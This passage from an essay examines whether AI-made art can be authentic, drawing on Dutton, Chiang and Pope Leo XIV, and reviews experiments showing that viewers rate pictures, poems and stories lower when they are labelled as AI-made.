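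He takes a further example from the philosopher John Dewey, in which an object people had enjoyed as a primitive carving turns out to be an accident of nature, like driftwood. They can still call it jagged or fragile, and perhaps graceful, but it no longer makes sense to call it witty or economical. They can still enjoy it, but they no longer admire it, at least in the sense that includes esteem for a maker.

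### The achievement argument

People who think that generative AI weakens the authenticity of art rarely set out their reasoning in steps. Dutton's account makes it fairly easy to do so:

1. People value a work of art partly as something a person achieved.
2. Generative AI removes that achievement, or hides it.
3. So a work made with generative AI loses that part of its value.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the word "partly" limits it. A generated picture of a gannet could have no worth as an achievement and still be very attractive as decoration.

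Koestler would deny the opening premise, because he thought a picture's worth lies entirely in the picture itself. This is doubtful as a description of how people behave. The psychologist George Newman has tested why people prefer originals in experiments that build on Dutton's idea of performance, as the British artists' organisation a-n reports. Whether people are right to care is a separate matter. Dutton thought that an interest in origins is part of the concept of art, so theorists who dismiss it attack "the very idea of art itself". This strong claim proves less than he seems to think. A shopper can reply that they want a picture of a gannet, not art. Dutton has shown that this shopper isn't interested in art as he understands it, but not that the shopper has made a mistake. Still, many buyers care who drew the picture, and the Smith example shows that they can care without being snobs.

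The premise about AI is easier to challenge, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has made the best-known case for it. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) proposes that art results from making a lot of choices. Someone who writes a 10,000-word story makes about 10,000 choices, while someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100. Chiang thought the software could fill in the rest either by averaging the choices of many other writers, which gives bland work, or by mimicking one writer, which gives derivative work.

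Chiang called AI fiction "terrible" in 2024, but models have improved enormously since. His argument still holds, though, because even if a generated story were superb, the person who typed the prompt would have made only about 1% of the choices in it.

Counting choices is not a good test, however. Pound's poem about the Metro has 14 words, so by that count it contains about a seventh as many choices as the prompt. But Pound chose every word of his poem, whereas the prompter did not choose most of what appears in a generated picture. Chiang makes a similar point when he insists that art requires choices at every scale, and that the small ones made during execution matter as much as the large ones made at the start. A better test is what share of the choices that matter in the finished work were made by the person who claims it.

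For some AI users that share is large, as Chiang concedes. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at 20 for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery, or about 5,000 for each picture shown. Selection on this scale is hard work but gives less control than it might seem to, because picking one image out of 5,000 narrows the field only about as far as 12 or 13 yes-or-no decisions would (2¹² is 4,096 and 2¹³ is 8,192). Miller also wrote detailed prompts and had the software revise the images again and again, which helps his case more. Chiang thinks a person who controlled an image closely enough in this way would deserve to be called an artist. The critic Matteo Wong goes further, and the subtitle of his *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024) calls AI art real but not revolutionary.

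Chiang doubted that anybody would build a tool for such people, since companies want to sell software that produces pictures with little effort. This has mattered less than he expected. Heer (2026), in *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, describes a visit to Paul Freeman, an artist with a ten-week residency at Calgary's Central Library. Freeman had used Anthropic's Claude, with a little help from ChatGPT, to write custom image software, although he had never opened a command-line window before. He starts with a small image, divides it into four, expands each part slowly, and keeps adjusting the results in Photoshop. In the 1990s he did much the same with photocopiers, enlarging collages section by section until they filled a wall and keeping the odd marks the machines left. Heer thought the new work clearly came from the same mind as the old.

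Heydon (2026) argues in *The AI Artist Paradox* that there is no such thing as an AI artist, because the person who types the prompt is not the artist whether or not the generator has agency. If the generator has no agency, it is the artwork, its developers are the artists, and the person is a consumer. If it has agency, it is the artist and the person is a client.

One argument against crediting people who use AI holds that if the AI has agency, it is the artist, and if it doesn't, the user is only a customer of the company that made it. This is quite convincing for someone who types one line and accepts the result, but it fails as a general proof because each half would also rule out artists whom nearly everyone accepts. Cameras have no agency and were invented by other people, yet photographers are not merely the camera company's customers. Film directors get credit for films even though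 actors and cinematographers have agency. The conceptual artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for his *Wall Drawings* and left other people to carry them out, which is uncomfortably similar to prompting. The difference is that people who know how those drawings were made admire LeWitt for the instructions rather than for a steady hand, and whoever drew the lines can take credit for them.

Dutton's account allows for this kind of adjustment. He had no objection to speeded-up piano recordings as long as listeners knew about them, and he expected people to start admiring the "tempo-engineering" instead. He thought inventions such as the airbrush and the synthesiser keep changing what counts as an achievement without making achievement irrelevant. On this view, a picture of a gannet made with one prompt embodies achievements, but most of them belong to the engineers and to the artists whose pictures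 trained the software, and a small one belongs to the person who typed the prompt. The picture is a bit like the Grand Canyon if an all-powerful God had made it, a result that the philosopher Kendall Walton, quoted by Dutton, calls "too easy to be impressive".

None of this means that effort is what counts. Van Meegeren worked extremely hard.

### The photography comparison

Photographers faced the complaint that a machine does the work long before AI users did. The poet Charles Baudelaire, reviewing the Paris Salon of 1859, dismissed photography as a refuge for failed painters. Chiang suspects that photography did not look like an art at first because the operator seemed to have little to decide beyond setting up the camera and starting the exposure. People then discovered a vast number of choices a photographer can make, and these choices show in the difference between amateur and professional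 photographs. He doubts that a text box allows as many choices.

That seems the right test, and people can run it. If someone with ten years' practice on image generators makes visibly better or more personal pictures than someone with an afternoon's, the medium rewards skill. Freeman's work is slight evidence that it does, though his skill came mostly from 30 years of making pictures in other ways.

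The history of photography shows that "a machine made it" is a bad reason to deny that something is art, but not that artists will widely adopt every machine. Scanography, which uses the effects of digital scanners, has remained a niche. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview published by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang sees about the same potential for generative AI in creative writing, because he cannot picture a technology that gives a writer more control over sentences. Photographers such as Ansel Adams also earned their reputations for their photography, not for skill in painting.

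AI removes the achievement from art made with a single prompt, but not from Freeman's work, and it removes some of it for the many people in between. The claim that AI *hides* achievement may apply best to careful artists. When the Calgary library announced a residency for an artist who would use AI, nearly 3,000 people signed a petition against it and the mayor called it a "terrible idea". They had reasons unrelated to skill, including AI companies' use of artists' work without consent. But according to Heer, few people assumed that an artist might use AI deliberately and with some thought. An ordinary viewer can't see weeks of reworking in the finished piece, so the artist gets roughly the credit due to someone who typed a sentence.

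### When nobody meant it

Some works matter to people even though they are not achievements. During the Paris Olympics, Google ran an advertisement in which a father uses its Gemini model to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete, then withdrew the advertisement after a backlash. Chiang observes that nobody expects a child's fan letter to be extraordinary. A letter the girl wrote herself would probably have resembled many others, but it would matter to the athlete because she meant it. A letter from Gemini would lack that sincerity, even if it were better written.

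This objection rests on expressive authenticity, which the achievement argument doesn't address. Chiang regards a novel or a painting as an act of communication too, so its value lies partly in who is speaking and when, just as an apology can be sincere without being original.

The feeling in a work therefore can't settle whether the work is authentic. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites studies in which AI-generated music scored about as well as human music on aesthetic experience and emotional communication, and concludes that expressing or evoking emotion is no longer enough to tell the two apart. A song can sound heartbroken even if no one was sad when it was made. This was already true of some songs by professional songwriters, though they had at least been sad at some point.

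A person may also mean something by words or pictures that a machine supplied, just as people mean the verses in the greeting cards they send. Chiang notes that people don't copy out a card's verse in their own handwriting, because that would feel dishonest. Signing a printed card endorses the verse, and the recipient knows the sender didn't write it. Someone who presents a picture openly as AI-made can endorse it in the same way, but endorsing a picture expresses less than making one.

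### The Pope and the artist

In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told artists and curators at the Vatican that algorithms lack the human spark, whereas "authentic culture and art preserve this spark" (Lee, 2026, *Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI*). In a social media post that month, he wrote that the difference between human art and what a machine generates from "millions of images created by others" is ontological before it is aesthetic.

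An ontological difference is a difference in what kind of thing something is, so a beautiful AI altarpiece would not refute the Pope's view, just as beautiful driftwood would not refute Dewey's. The Pope appears to be talking about what a machine produces, and his words do not obviously condemn an artist who uses one. His tone was not mainly critical, and Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo* (2026) quotes him as telling the artists that the Church looks on them "with esteem, gratitude and hope".

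In *An open letter to Pope Leo XIV in defence of AI-generated art*, the French Turkish artist and curator Sarp Kerem Yavuz (2026) calls the Pope's distinction, which he took as an attack on artists like himself, a false dichotomy. He argues that people have always made art with tools, from the brush onwards, and that AI is the latest. He admits that AI can produce images without purpose or craft, but replies that a digital camera on autofocus can produce blurry, over-exposed ones. In his view, artists choose how far to control their tools, and some control AI masterfully.

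Yavuz gives two examples of artists who made good use of awkward technology. Richard Mosse photographed rebels in eastern Congo on infrared film that the US military developed to detect camouflage, so the fighters appear surrounded by pink. Jon Rafman made a body of work entirely from screenshots of Google Street View. Mosse's work is a weak comparison for AI-assisted art, since he still chose where to stand, whom to photograph and when. Rafman's is much closer, because engineers sent out the cameras to map streets, with no known artistic purpose, and he only found the images. Yavuz says that by the Pope's reasoning Rafman's work might also count as ontologically lacking.

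The Pope could reasonably answer that the human spark in Rafman's work lies in the act of finding. But anyone who gives that answer has to let Miller and Freeman give it too. The line then falls where Yavuz wants it, between people who choose with care and people who don't.

Yavuz's reply is weaker on the point about other people's images. Unlike a brush, a generator gets its abilities from a very large number of pictures that other people made. Chiang thinks this is why prompting differs from ordinary artistic influence, and he likes the programmer Simon Willison's description of AI training as "money laundering for copyrighted data". Rafman also borrows, but he takes pictures that nobody composed and says where he got them.

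### One gannet, four histories

Suppose that four illustrators sell prints of a diving gannet at the same market. The prints are identical, but they were produced in different ways.

| How the gannet came about | Nominal authenticity | Expressive authenticity |
|---|---|---|
| Painted by hand over nine days | Yes | Probably, unless it was hack work |
| Generated from one prompt, with a label that admits it | Yes | Very little |
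| Generated, then repainted over three weeks, with a label that admits it | Yes | Depends on what the illustrator changed |
| Generated from one prompt and sold as hand-painted | No | Very little |

The hand-painted gannet has the safest claim to authenticity of the four, but painting by hand guarantees only how the picture was made. The angle of the wings may record something the illustrator noticed and cared about if she has watched gannets off the Scottish coast for years, but it probably doesn't if she copied a photograph to a calendar company's deadline.

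The print next to it is labelled as AI-generated, so the seller has been honest and a buyer has no grounds for complaint. But there isn't much to admire the seller for, apart from the idea of depicting a gannet. The print could still be authentic under Dutton's definition, which includes the values of a society as well as those of an individual, because it could fairly express what a culture thinks a gannet looks like. This was part of the point of Sheridan's *Galatea*.

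The repainted gannet is the hardest to judge. The three weeks the illustrator spent on it aren't enough to make it hers, since she may have only tidied minor details like feathers. If she changed the pose, the light and the sea until the picture matched something she had in mind, it is hers in nearly the same sense as the hand-painted one. She might also care more about some parts than others, like the Chinese painter who lets AI do backgrounds but never a character's face. Under the definitions used here, the print started out as AI-generated and becomes AI-assisted once most of its visible form is her work, though there is no exact point at which this happens.

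The fraudulent gannet and the openly generated one have the same history and differ only in a sentence on the label. Undisclosed AI use leads the buyer to admire nine days of brushwork that never took place, as Smith admired the pianist's fingers. The objection to this deception, which an honest label would remove completely, does not depend on whether AI-generated work can be art. Yavuz and the Pope could both share this objection, and so could Koestler, who thought a picture's origin irrelevant to its beauty.

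Disclosure does not answer the other objection. Someone who thinks that a picture of a gannet made from one prompt expresses nothing, or was too easy to make to be impressive, will still think so after reading the label. This is a judgement about worth, and the seller can reasonably dispute it, as the Belfast gallery did. It is therefore a mistake to treat disclosed AI work as a kind of fraud, or to think that disclosing the software should end the argument.

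Many sellers don't say how a picture was made. Whether this is misleading depends on what buyers assume. Dutton noted that critics of piano recordings usually assume that the pianist's ten fingers made the sounds. Buyers at a craft market can still assume that somebody drew a picture of a gannet, even if its label gives only the price. They have no reason to assume this on a website full of generated pictures, so an illustrator who did draw the bird has to say so there and hope that buyers believe it.

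## How an AI label changes the judgement of a work

People usually rate a work a little lower when it is labelled as AI-made. Researchers have tested this with paintings, music, poems, stories and news headlines. The drop tends to be small when people rate how much they like a work, and larger when they rate how profound it is or what it is worth.

Several teams have independently found that people judge a work less favourably when they are told that AI made it. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants in total, in which people liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as made by AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites a study in which people rated an image before they knew who had made it, and thought less of it after learning that AI had.

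### The same pictures under two labels

*Humans versus AI* (2023), by Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues, used 30 pictures from Artbreeder, a website that generates images. Half were abstract and half showed recognisable things. In the first of two studies, 149 people rated all 30 online, and each picture was labelled "human-created" or "AI-created" at random for each person. They scored every picture from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it, how beautiful and profound it was, and how much money it would be worth.

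People rated pictures higher on all four questions when the label said a human had made them than when it said AI had. The gap was small for liking (d = 0.17) and beauty (0.22), and larger for profundity (0.47) and worth (0.61). In the second study, 148 new people rated the same pictures, and the human label raised liking by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

Some raters may not have believed the labels. The researchers threw out 113 of 4,470 answers in the first study because the rater gave the wrong label when asked, but they did not ask whether people trusted the labels. If some raters suspected a trick, believing an AI label lowers ratings by more than these figures suggest.

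In their first experiment, Horton and colleagues used 28 images. Half were lesser-known paintings by artists such as Andy Warhol and Paul Gauguin, and half were AI images in the same styles. The researchers paired the images by style and, for each of 119 people, labelled one image in every pair as human-made and the other as AI-made, regardless of their real origin. People then rated the images on eight qualities from 1 to 7.

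Images with an AI label scored 0.18 points lower overall (d = 0.51). The gap was largest for how expensive (0.57) and how skilfully painted (0.48) an image seemed, and smallest for how bright (0.21) and how inspiring (0.22) it was. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

Horton and colleagues ran this experiment and the next one in 2017 and 2018, years before Midjourney. The people who marked down AI pictures had not seen their feeds fill up with them, and few can have heard arguments about training data or illustrators losing work. Those grievances may well increase the penalty now, but they can't fully explain it.

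An overall d of 0.51 looks much bigger than the liking and beauty gaps that Bellaiche and colleagues found, but Horton and colleagues used the spread of each person's own differences, which usually gives a larger d. The published results of Bellaiche and colleagues allow the same calculation, because dividing the t statistic of a paired test by the square root of the number of people gives exactly this kind of d. For liking, t was 2.644 with 149 people, so

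d = 2.644 / √149 = 0.22.

| Question | *Humans versus AI*, as published | *Humans versus AI*, recalculated | Horton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 0.29 | Not asked |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 0.63 | Not asked |
| Skill | Not asked | Not asked | 0.48 |
| Price or worth | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

When measured on the same scale, the label's effects on liking were very similar in the two experiments, although one team worked about five years after the other and used different pictures. If people's differences in liking follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that about 60 people in 100 liked the human-labelled pictures better on average.

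The overall gap of 0.18 points that Horton and colleagues found is also smaller than its effect size (d = 0.51) suggests. Ratings of the same images in a pilot study had a standard deviation of 1.21, and dividing the gap by that instead gives a d of about 0.15, which is small by the usual standards.

### Taking away the comparison

Horton and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether seeing both labels together had inflated the penalty. Of its 415 participants, one group saw the same 28 images, all with an AI label, and another saw them with no labels.

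Most of the differences in complexity, colour and similar qualities disappeared, but the AI-label group still thought the images were less expensive and less skilful. They were also less likely to call the images art, though 87% of them accepted the vast majority as art. However, no participants were told that a human had made the images. The researchers assumed that people who see an unlabelled painting take it for human work. That was reasonable in 2018, when a pilot group thought most of these images looked human-made, but it would be risky today.

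An AI label is relevant to judgements of a picture's skill and price. Someone who calls a picture less skilfully painted because nobody painted it hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and someone who guesses that AI pictures sell for less may be right about the market. But the label gives no information about how bright or colourful a picture is, so the lower scores for brightness and colour in the first experiment were the clearest sign of prejudice. Those were also the gaps that faded when people saw only one kind of label.

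Liking falls somewhere in between, because an AI label can't change how a picture looks, but people can like a picture for reasons other than its appearance.

### What the pooled studies add

Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), averaged the effects of AI labels across the available experiments. The label had a small negative effect on perception, such as judgements of colour and shape, and on feeling, which includes liking, beauty and awe. It had a moderate negative effect on judgements of meaning, which include profundity, creativity and the skill that viewers credit to the maker.

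The result for perception is the weakest of the three because it is based on 16 effect sizes from six studies. De Rooij had 94 effect sizes for feeling and 49 for meaning, each from more than 25 studies. The total is 159, but Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive…*, reports that de Rooij extracted 191 from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. Some evidently were not included in these three averages.

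The individual experiments fit this pattern well, with an AI label slightly lowering ratings of liking and beauty and lowering ratings of profundity and skill more. But results also vary between studies by more than chance would produce, even after de Rooij accounted for several differences between them. De Rooij concludes that the bias is probably not a fixed feature of how people respond to art, and told Dolan that it nearly disappears in some settings.

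Older participants showed a stronger bias and younger ones a much weaker bias, which de Rooij takes as a hint that attitudes are shifting between generations. If so, the penalty may fade as it did for photography. The evidence for a generational shift is limited, because a meta-analysis usually has to compare the average ages of whole studies, and studies with young participants tend to differ in other ways. For example, many laboratory experiments recruit students, so a weak effect among the young and a weak effect in laboratories could be partly the same finding. When Bellaiche and colleagues compared individuals within their first study, age made no significant difference to the gap on any of the four questions.

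De Rooij also found that online experiments gave stronger evidence of bias than experiments in laboratories and galleries. On a survey website, the label is nearly the only thing a person knows about the picture. A gallery visitor can also see the work's size and surface, and may be distracted by a companion. De Rooij has funding for new studies in galleries and museums and expected the first results in late 2026.

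It is less clear whether an AI label does more harm to recognisable or abstract pictures, because the findings conflict. In the meta-analysis, the label lowered ratings of meaning less for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract ones, but it lowered ratings of feeling more. Bellaiche and colleagues found in their first study that the label mattered more for recognisable pictures on both liking and profundity, but they found no such difference in their second.

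### Poems and stories

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) tests the label on writing, in more experiments than anyone has run on pictures. The first involved 1,383 Americans and six pieces by ChatGPT, three fictional and three factual, about the moon landing, the disappearance of the aviator Amelia Earhart and the Mona Lisa. Some participants read that ChatGPT had written the pieces and others that "an author" had. The label made no meaningful difference to their ratings of quality, creativity or enjoyment.

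The team then gave another 1,342 people poems about impermanence, regret and memory, and this time readers rated the poems lower when they thought ChatGPT had written them. The effect was small (d = 0.18 for creativity and about 0.14 for quality and enjoyment) and came largely from poems in the first person. The obvious interpretation was that readers object to a machine expressing personal feelings such as regret, but not to one describing an event such as the moon landing.

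Later experiments did not support this theory. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, the first of which was the poem experiment. When the researchers compared first-person and third-person stories using a newer model, readers marked down AI work in both. The penalty seemed smaller for stories about aliens in one test, but a repeat did not show the same reduction. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty in one experiment and made no difference in the next two. Having people first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities didn't reduce it either.

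Across all the experiments, disclosing the use of AI lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%. If the hand-drawn gannet from the earlier example scored 4.9 out of 7, that drop would bring it to about 4.6. The penalty is persistent but modest, though calling it "sticky" may make it sound much larger.

The small size also helps to explain the first result. If the true effect is a d of 0.15, an experiment that splits 1,383 people into two groups will detect it about four times in five, so one miss is not very surprising. The researchers left the moon-landing experiment out of their 16 because it included factual writing, and they report that including it hardly changes the average.

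In their last experiment, Raj and colleagues tested whether the penalty arose because ChatGPT's stories were poor and the label made readers more willing to notice. They replaced those stories with five winners of the *Writer's Digest* competitions of 2018 to 2022, which people almost certainly wrote without AI. Readers who believed that an AI model had written the winning stories still found them less appealing.

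The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and the penalty for an AI label showed no sign of fading in that time. AI writing has improved greatly since then, and far more people now use it. The researchers leave open whether these changes might make readers more tolerant of AI writing or more annoyed by it.

### When AI only helped

Few professional artists type one prompt and sell the result, so how people judge AI-assisted work matters more to most of them than how people judge fully AI-generated work. Experiments have variously found that partial use of AI lowers people's opinion of a work less than full use does, that both lower it equally, and that the effect depends on what the AI did.

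In Horton and colleagues' sixth experiment, a representative sample of 527 Americans saw a painting labelled either human-made or AI-made, then a second painting described to everyone as a collaboration between an artist called Avery Taylor and an AI program. People rated the collaboration 0.58 points less creative than the painting labelled human-made and 0.46 points more creative than the one labelled AI-made. They also estimated that it took about 16 hours less to make than the "human" painting and 11 hours more than the "AI" one.

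How much credit people gave Taylor depended on what they had seen first. Those who had just looked at an AI painting thought Taylor had done 54% of the work on the collaboration, while those who had just looked at a human painting put Taylor's share at 37%. Both groups had read the same sentence about the same collaborative painting. An artist who uses AI may therefore get more credit when exhibiting beside people who use more of it.

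Raj and colleagues found that readers marked a story down about as much when they were told a person had written it with an AI model as when they were told the model had written it. In an experiment with prize-winning stories, the two groups told about AI gave ratings 0.393 and 0.390 points lower than the group told that a person had worked alone. An earlier experiment with stories written by ChatGPT gave similar results.

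Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, distinguished two kinds of AI help. They first collected 407 short essays and stories. Some writers worked alone, some wrote a draft and had it polished by a version of ChatGPT that could not add new content, and others had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions. Then 786 other people each rated six of the texts out of five stars, and about half of these raters learned how the writers had worked.

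Raters gave both essays and stories lower ratings when told that ChatGPT had drafted them. When told that it had only edited them, they gave lower ratings to stories but not to essays. Perhaps people see the wording of a story as the writer's job, but care less about who edits an argument about healthy living. When the writer had worked alone, telling raters this made no significant difference to the ratings.

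The raters also disagreed with one another more after learning about the use of AI. Those who were confident in their own writing cut their ratings of AI-drafted essays by 0.32 stars. Less confident raters changed their ratings less, marking down AI-drafted essays by 0.23 stars. Editors and fellow writers may therefore judge AI-assisted writers more harshly than the public does.

Texts that ChatGPT had drafted got higher ratings than unaided ones, possibly even after disclosure, so the label did not necessarily leave these writers worse off than if they had avoided AI. This comparison can't show that AI caused the higher ratings, because the writers chose how to work. Label studies measure only the penalty for disclosing AI use, but an artist deciding whether to use AI will also consider what it adds.

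Messer (2024), in *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, compared AI help with the idea to AI help with the execution. All 278 participants saw the same landscape and read that an artist had painted it in oil on canvas. The versions differed in whether the artist came up with the idea alone or by brainstorming with a chatbot, and in whether the artist designed the layout alone or arranged it from compositions that an AI tool supplied.

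| Source of the idea | Source of the layout | Liking (out of 10) | Counts as art (out of 10) | Admiration for the artist (shorter scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | Artist | 7.90 | 8.25 | 4.96 |
| AI | Artist | 7.40 | 7.96 | 4.19 |
| Artist | AI | 6.35 | 5.90 | 3.66 |
| AI | AI | 7.01 | 6.66 | 3.60 |

Messer concludes that getting ideas from AI does not harm the painting, but getting the layout from AI does. That is broadly right, but the average for AI ideas combines two opposite differences that nearly cancel out. An AI idea went with a liking score half a point lower when the artist did the layout, and two-thirds of a point higher when AI did. With only about 70 people in each group, either difference could be due to chance. The harm to the artist's reputation was clearer. Brainstorming with a chatbot cut admiration for the artist from 4.96 to 4.19 even when the artist designed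 the layout.

Liking fell from 7.90 to 6.35 when AI supplied the layout, a large drop compared with the differences in most label studies. The procedure may have made the drop larger. Before rating the painting, participants saw a screenshot of the AI tool and answered questions about whether the artist had used AI for the idea and the layout, so they were almost certainly thinking about the AI as well as the landscape.

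### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what people had to compare. Horton's participants had just judged a painting attributed to either a human or a machine, so they could easily place the collaboration below the human or above the machine. Raj's readers saw one text and one statement about it, so they had nothing to compare it with that would let them place "with AI" halfway between human and AI work.

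The wording of the label probably matters too. Raj's readers learned that a person had used an AI model to write a story, which could mean anything from checking the spelling to having the model write the whole story from a one-sentence prompt. A suspicious reader will assume the AI did most of the work and rate the story accordingly. Li's raters knew that ChatGPT had only edited the text, and Messer's participants knew that the artist had done the painting, so they had less reason for suspicion. This suggests that an illustrator would do better to write "I drew the bird, and Photoshop filled in the sky" than "AI-assisted". But this is only an inference from separate experiments, because none of these teams compared a vague and a precise description of the same work.

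The effect of an AI label also depends on the purpose of the work. In another of Messer's experiments, 159 people saw paintings by an artist who either wanted to express inner feelings or planned to sell the pictures on stock-image websites. Learning that AI had assisted lowered the "counts as art" score from 8.85 to 5.79 out of 10 for the expressive paintings, but only from 7.69 to 6.10 for the stock images. The illustrator with the seabird prints may therefore lose less by admitting to using AI than a gallery painter would, partly because buyers expect less self-expression from a gannet print.

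In *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 Americans to imagine learning that AI alone had made their favourite work of art, and 62% said they would like it less. Asked whether people who make art with AI are artists, 13% said yes, 31% said no, 42% said yes only if they give the AI significant guidance, and the rest were unsure. With so few people, each figure could easily be off by eight points, and imagining that AI made a favourite work is more dramatic than reading a label. But the 42% show that many people want to know how much the person did before they decide whether that person is an artist, and the label "AI-made" doesn't tell them.

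### The objection that AI is not an artist

De Rooij's more basic objection is that many of these experiments, including much of the research in the meta-analysis, present AI as an artist that works by itself. In practice, de Rooij told Dolan, artists use AI as "a responsive material". An autonomous machine artist makes people think of robots replacing humans, so participants may be reacting to a science-fiction story that doesn't happen in real studios.

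Some experiments describe AI in ways that play down the human role in AI-assisted art. Horton's participants read that Avery Taylor's partner was a program "capable of imagining and painting entirely of its own accord", a description unlikely to appear on a gallery label. Even the plain label "AI-created" omits a person who spent weeks on the picture.

The penalty also applies when AI is presented as a person's tool. Raj and colleagues described it that way, and readers still marked the writing down. In Messer's study, the artist was in charge throughout, chose among suggested layouts and painted the canvas by hand, yet the painting was marked down more than most works credited to AI alone. "AI-made" is also an accurate description of many pictures outside galleries. A cafe owner who types a line and prints the resulting picture of a gannet has not used AI as a responsive material in any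 interesting sense.

The objection is much stronger for artists like Paul Freeman in Calgary, who built his own software and reworked its output for weeks. Messer's remaining experiment comes closest to such a case. All 116 participants read about an artist who generated landscapes with AI and then painted them on canvas. Some were told that the artist used an ordinary commercial generator. Others were told that the artist had trained the AI on the artist's own pictures and wanted to combine a human view of nature with a machine's. The second description raised the "counts as art" score from 5.85 to 7.97 out of 10, though people didn't like the paintings any better. No participants were told that the paintings were made without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation removed the whole penalty or only part of it.

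De Rooij's point therefore limits how far the results apply. They are a fair guide to how viewers respond when they learn only that AI made a picture, but they probably overstate the loss for an artist who can explain the process to an audience that listens. They also apply only to people who have a belief about who made the work. As *Beauty Is Human* points out, label studies fix that belief in advance, so they cannot show how people form it without a label. The customers in the cafe may never wonder who made the gannet on the wall, and in that case there is no penalty.

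## Why a label changes the judgement

A shopper who learns that an AI generator drew the gannet could value the print less for several reasons. The shopper may think it took no work, find less meaning in it, miss the mind behind it, consider it inauthentic, believe that only people can create, or dislike how the company trained its software. Some of these objections are easier for an illustrator to address than others. An illustrator can show buyers how much work a picture took, but can do little to change a belief that only people can create.

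### Effort

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging a thing's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. *Humans versus AI* credits the finding to Kruger and colleagues, who observed the habit in judgements of poems, paintings and suits of armour. The habit is reasonable, since few people know how to judge armour and careful work usually takes longer. But if people assume that software made a picture in seconds, an AI label will lower their opinion of it.

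In the second study of *Humans versus AI*, people guessed that a picture had taken more effort and time when its label credited a human. With emotion, story and personal meaning held constant, each extra point of perceived effort went with 0.23 more points of liking for pictures labelled as human-made, but only 0.11 for those labelled as AI-made, on five-point scales. The researchers suggest that the effort heuristic may exist only for human work, but since 0.11 is above zero, a weaker version seems to apply to AI work too. When people judged what a picture was worth, perceived effort mattered about equally under both labels, and it mattered more than emotion, story or meaning.

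These are correlations, because nobody varied how much work people thought a picture had taken. *Putting the Art in Artificial* (Chamberlain, Mullin and colleagues, 2018) came closer by studying people who watched robots draw. In 2015 the artist Patrick Tresset showed an installation called *5 Robots Named Paul* at the BOZAR arts centre in Brussels. Each robot was an arm with a biro and a webcam, and together they drew visitors who sat for them. The researchers questioned 145 visitors at the installation. They also showed drawings to 97 people in a university library in Leuven who learned only that robots had made them, and to another group who learned nothing about the maker.

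People thought less of the drawings when told only that robots had made them, but the bias reversed among visitors who had seen the robots at work. This fits the effort heuristic, though the researchers put more weight on the robots' lifelike behaviour. The robots seemed to glance up at the sitter and check their progress, but these movements were for show, since each drawing came from a single photograph taken at the start. Some visitors called the fastest robot "nervous" or "a bit mad".

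The comparison is also flawed because the researchers did not assign people to the groups at random. The Brussels visitors had chosen to go to an arts centre, were on average 11 years older than the people in the library, and could have their own portrait drawn by the robot. Their warm response may therefore be due as much to who they were and the occasion as to the visible labour.

### Story and meaning

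People in the second study of *Humans versus AI* also found more emotion, more personal meaning and more of a story in a picture when the label credited a human. Each extra point on the story rating went with 0.23 more points of liking under the AI label and 0.14 more under the human label. The gap in liking between the two labels was therefore smaller when viewers saw more of a story in the picture.

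The same estimates allow a comparison between pictures that people rated alike. Take one that scores 3 out of 5 for both effort and story, with emotion and meaning also equal. Changing its label from AI to human changes the predicted liking by

−0.28 + (3 × 0.12) − (3 × 0.09) = −0.19.

People liked pictures labelled "AI" slightly more than those labelled "human" when they credited both with equal effort, story, emotion and meaning. The "AI" label seems to lower liking because people credit AI pictures with less of these qualities.

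Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, propose that the bias against AI-labelled art starts when viewers try to work out what a picture means. They generated 200 paintings with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and kept 94 that people could not reliably identify as AI-made. In one experiment, 126 students rated some of these under randomly assigned labels. Half had to remember a four-digit number, saw each painting for half a second and rated it quickly on instinct. The other half looked at each painting for at least five seconds and considered its meaning before rating it. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.11 points out of 7 in the hurried group and 0.45 in the reflective group.

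That is a large difference, but the groups differed in viewing time, memory load and instructions. The instructions may have mattered most, because the reflective group had to consider the "intended creative meaning" of each painting, and anyone who looks for that in a picture labelled as AI-made will soon notice that it may not have one.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues tested whether captions could narrow the gap between the labels. About half of its 127 participants saw each painting with only a label. The rest also read a caption of about 30 words on what the painting showed and might suggest, such as that the muted greys and bright flecks in a snowy scene could evoke stillness or longing. The captions significantly narrowed the gap, apparently by making the paintings labelled as AI-made more interesting rather than more pleasant at first sight. GPT-4 had drafted the captions,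 so viewers seem not to need a human's account of what a picture means.

### The mind behind the work

Viewers may also care whether anyone thought or felt anything while making a picture. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* describes an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Winner and her colleagues, in which people judged a copy of an artwork. Some were told that the artist had made the copy, others that the artist's assistant or a forger had. People devalued the forger's copy most, but they also devalued the assistant's copy more than the artist's, though the artist had signed both and both would sell for the same amount. Winner thinks people believe they are "reading the traces of the artist's mind", which would explain the result, since the assistant's copy carries the traces of a different mind.

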